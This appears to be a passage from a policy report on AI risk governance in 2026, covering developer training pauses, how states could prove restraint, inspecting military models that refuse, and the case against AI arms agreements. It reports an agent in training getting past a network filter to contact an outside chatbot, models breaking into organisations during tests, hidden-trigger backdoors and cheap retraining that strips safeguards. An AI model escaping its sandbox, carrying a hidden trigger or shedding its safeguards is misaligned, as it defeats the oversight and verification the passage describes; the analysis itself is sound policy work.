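Developers have reacted to danger much faster than governments. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks) for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

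On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. The Press Trust of India reported that by 25 September OpenAI had said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they involved tools. Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned release of its next model.

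OpenAI took about five weeks to respond in the summer and at most five days in September. The hotline set up after the Cuban crisis took eight months. Like the US Navy after the loss of the *Thresher*, OpenAI did not need a rival's consent to act. The September incident suggests that the first pause had not solved the problem. The company's second response was broader.

Nobody outside the companies could confirm that they had stopped, and the companies decided when to start again. Competition may shorten such pauses. In February 2026 Anthropic had already weakened a promise to stop development if its safeguards fell behind, and would now continue if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Developers in the race models are also most careless when the competition is close.

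Outside inspectors could make a pause more credible. In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would too. On 29 September both companies signed the White House accord, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It covers how companies manage their models but not how the government uses them.

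### How a state could prove restraint

A government that does hold back still has to convince its rivals that it is doing so. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could do this if other states feared that powerful AI would give it a decisive lead. By restraint they mean a decision not to threaten those states' survival, even if the United States could easily do so. The purpose is self-interested, since a rival that expects to lose everything may attack first.

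Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. First, a lead in AI could make the penalty for breaking it too small to matter. A billion-dollar fine for breaking a treaty looks serious today but might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. Second, governments change. If each presidential election had a one-in-five chance of bringing an aggressive leader to power, there would be a 36 per cent chance of that happening in at least one of the next two. Even a leader who stays in office may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach.

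Signals that cost the sender something can help. Patell and Guest discuss several kinds, including these:

- **Tying hands** makes it expensive to break a promise later. A president who publicly vows to respect other states' sovereignty would lose credibility by attacking them. But American voters might not punish him for it, particularly if the attack seemed to benefit the country.
- **Sunk costs** are costs that a state pays now and cannot recover whatever it does later. For example, it might scrap an expensive missile defence project. An aggressive government might pay too, if it expected world domination in return.

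Suppose China believes there is a 30 per cent chance that the American government is aggressive. If every peaceful government and 90 per cent of aggressive ones would make a certain pledge, hearing it lowers China's estimate only to 28 per cent. If the pledge were so demanding that only 20 per cent of aggressive governments would make it, the estimate would fall to 8 per cent.

The pledge can weaken China's case for an attack without removing all doubt. Suppose China also sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can provide a decisive lead at all, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would get it first. The danger to China is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6 per cent, before the costly pledge and about 1.6 per cent after it. If an attack on American data centres had a 50 per cent chance of success, and China considered a major war as bad as American domination, it would have reason to attack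 only if the risk of war was below 3 per cent before the pledge, or below 0.8 per cent after it. Patell and Guest likewise think that restraint is hard to prove to a rival that is certain of all three dangers, but much easier to prove to one that is unsure.

A state can also try to remove its own option of aggression, for example by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern a model's behaviour, or by building chips that cannot run certain systems. Requiring several officials or Congress to approve particular uses can also make aggression harder. Rivals can read a law, which is an advantage, but Chinese officials also know that President Bush secretly set aside the surveillance law in 2001 and that Trump went to war with Iran without asking Congress. An American law would reassure those officials more if it had recently stopped a president who wanted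 to exceed its limits.

### Checking a model that refuses

If the United States promised that its military models would refuse to plan a first strike on another country's nuclear forces, and invited Chinese inspectors to check, they could work in stages.

| What inspectors do | What they could confirm | What they could not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Read the model's published instructions | The government has stated the rule | That the model ignores it |
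| Test one copy in a secure room | This copy refuses the requests they tried | That a secret password unlocks it |
| Compare its hash with the copy on a military server | The two files are identical | That other servers hold a different file |
| Count chips and measure electricity use | The approximate scale of American AI computing | What the chips are computing |

Testing can provide fairly strong evidence about one copy. If it refuses 3,000 varied requests out of 3,000, the inspectors can be about 95 per cent confident that it would comply with fewer than one in 1,000 requests of the same kind. But this is not evidence about whether it has a hidden trigger. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write unsafe code whenever the prompt stated a certain year, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

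Other copies are harder to check. Engineers could copy a model onto a classified network and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, which cost less than 20 cents, removed many of its safeguards. Satellites and electricity meters would not detect retraining on that scale.

The inspectors would also learn what the model can do, and might find weaknesses they could exploit. A neutral team could prevent this by running the tests and reporting only the results, but China would have to trust the team. Both sides might therefore prefer to limit very large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a lot of power for weeks. Inspectors could check that limit much more easily, although it would not control what the military did with the models it already had.

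### The case against agreements

Some critics think Washington should not sign agreements on AI at all. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for an American think tank, argue that "Beijing intends to cheat". American courts enforce treaties at home, so American companies would obey, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese ones did not. They also think China wants limits because it is behind and would gain from slowing the leader. They consider such limits impossible to verify, since one model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon. (The two acknowledge that Claude largely wrote the section of the article containing this last argument.)

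States have broken arms agreements before. Germany violated the Versailles treaty, and the Soviet Union built a secret biological weapons programme after signing the ban on such weapons. But agreements with inspections have done better. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden missile and left the treaty in 2019. By the time Russia's violation came to light, the treaty had removed a whole class of weapons from Europe for decades.

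Dodge and Hochberg themselves observe that other countries knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to act, so better inspection would not have solved the problem. It might not be enough for AI either, if a state could cheat and win before others reacted. If inspectors had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation in any one year, they would have an 83 per cent chance of catching it within five years, but only about a 9 per cent chance within three months. An agreement on AI is therefore safest where breaking it would bring no quick and decisive gain.

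The fear of losing an advantage applies to some agreements much more than others. A limit on training could hurt the leader, although it could also stop China from overtaking the United States if both sides kept to it. A duty to report an escaped agent, or to have a person approve an attack, would leave American laboratories free to build better models. Requiring approval might still slow a military response, which would be a disadvantage if the other side cheats. It is also not certain that the United States would comply more faithfully than China, given its surveillance after 2001 and the secret opinion on the boat strikes.

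Dodge and Hochberg would prefer to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them. That policy does not need China's consent, but like verification, it requires officials to know where chips are and who is using them. Dodge and Hochberg admit that current controls have serious gaps. Denying China the chips will fail unless governments learn to track them well enough, and if they do, they could use some of the same methods to check a shared limit.
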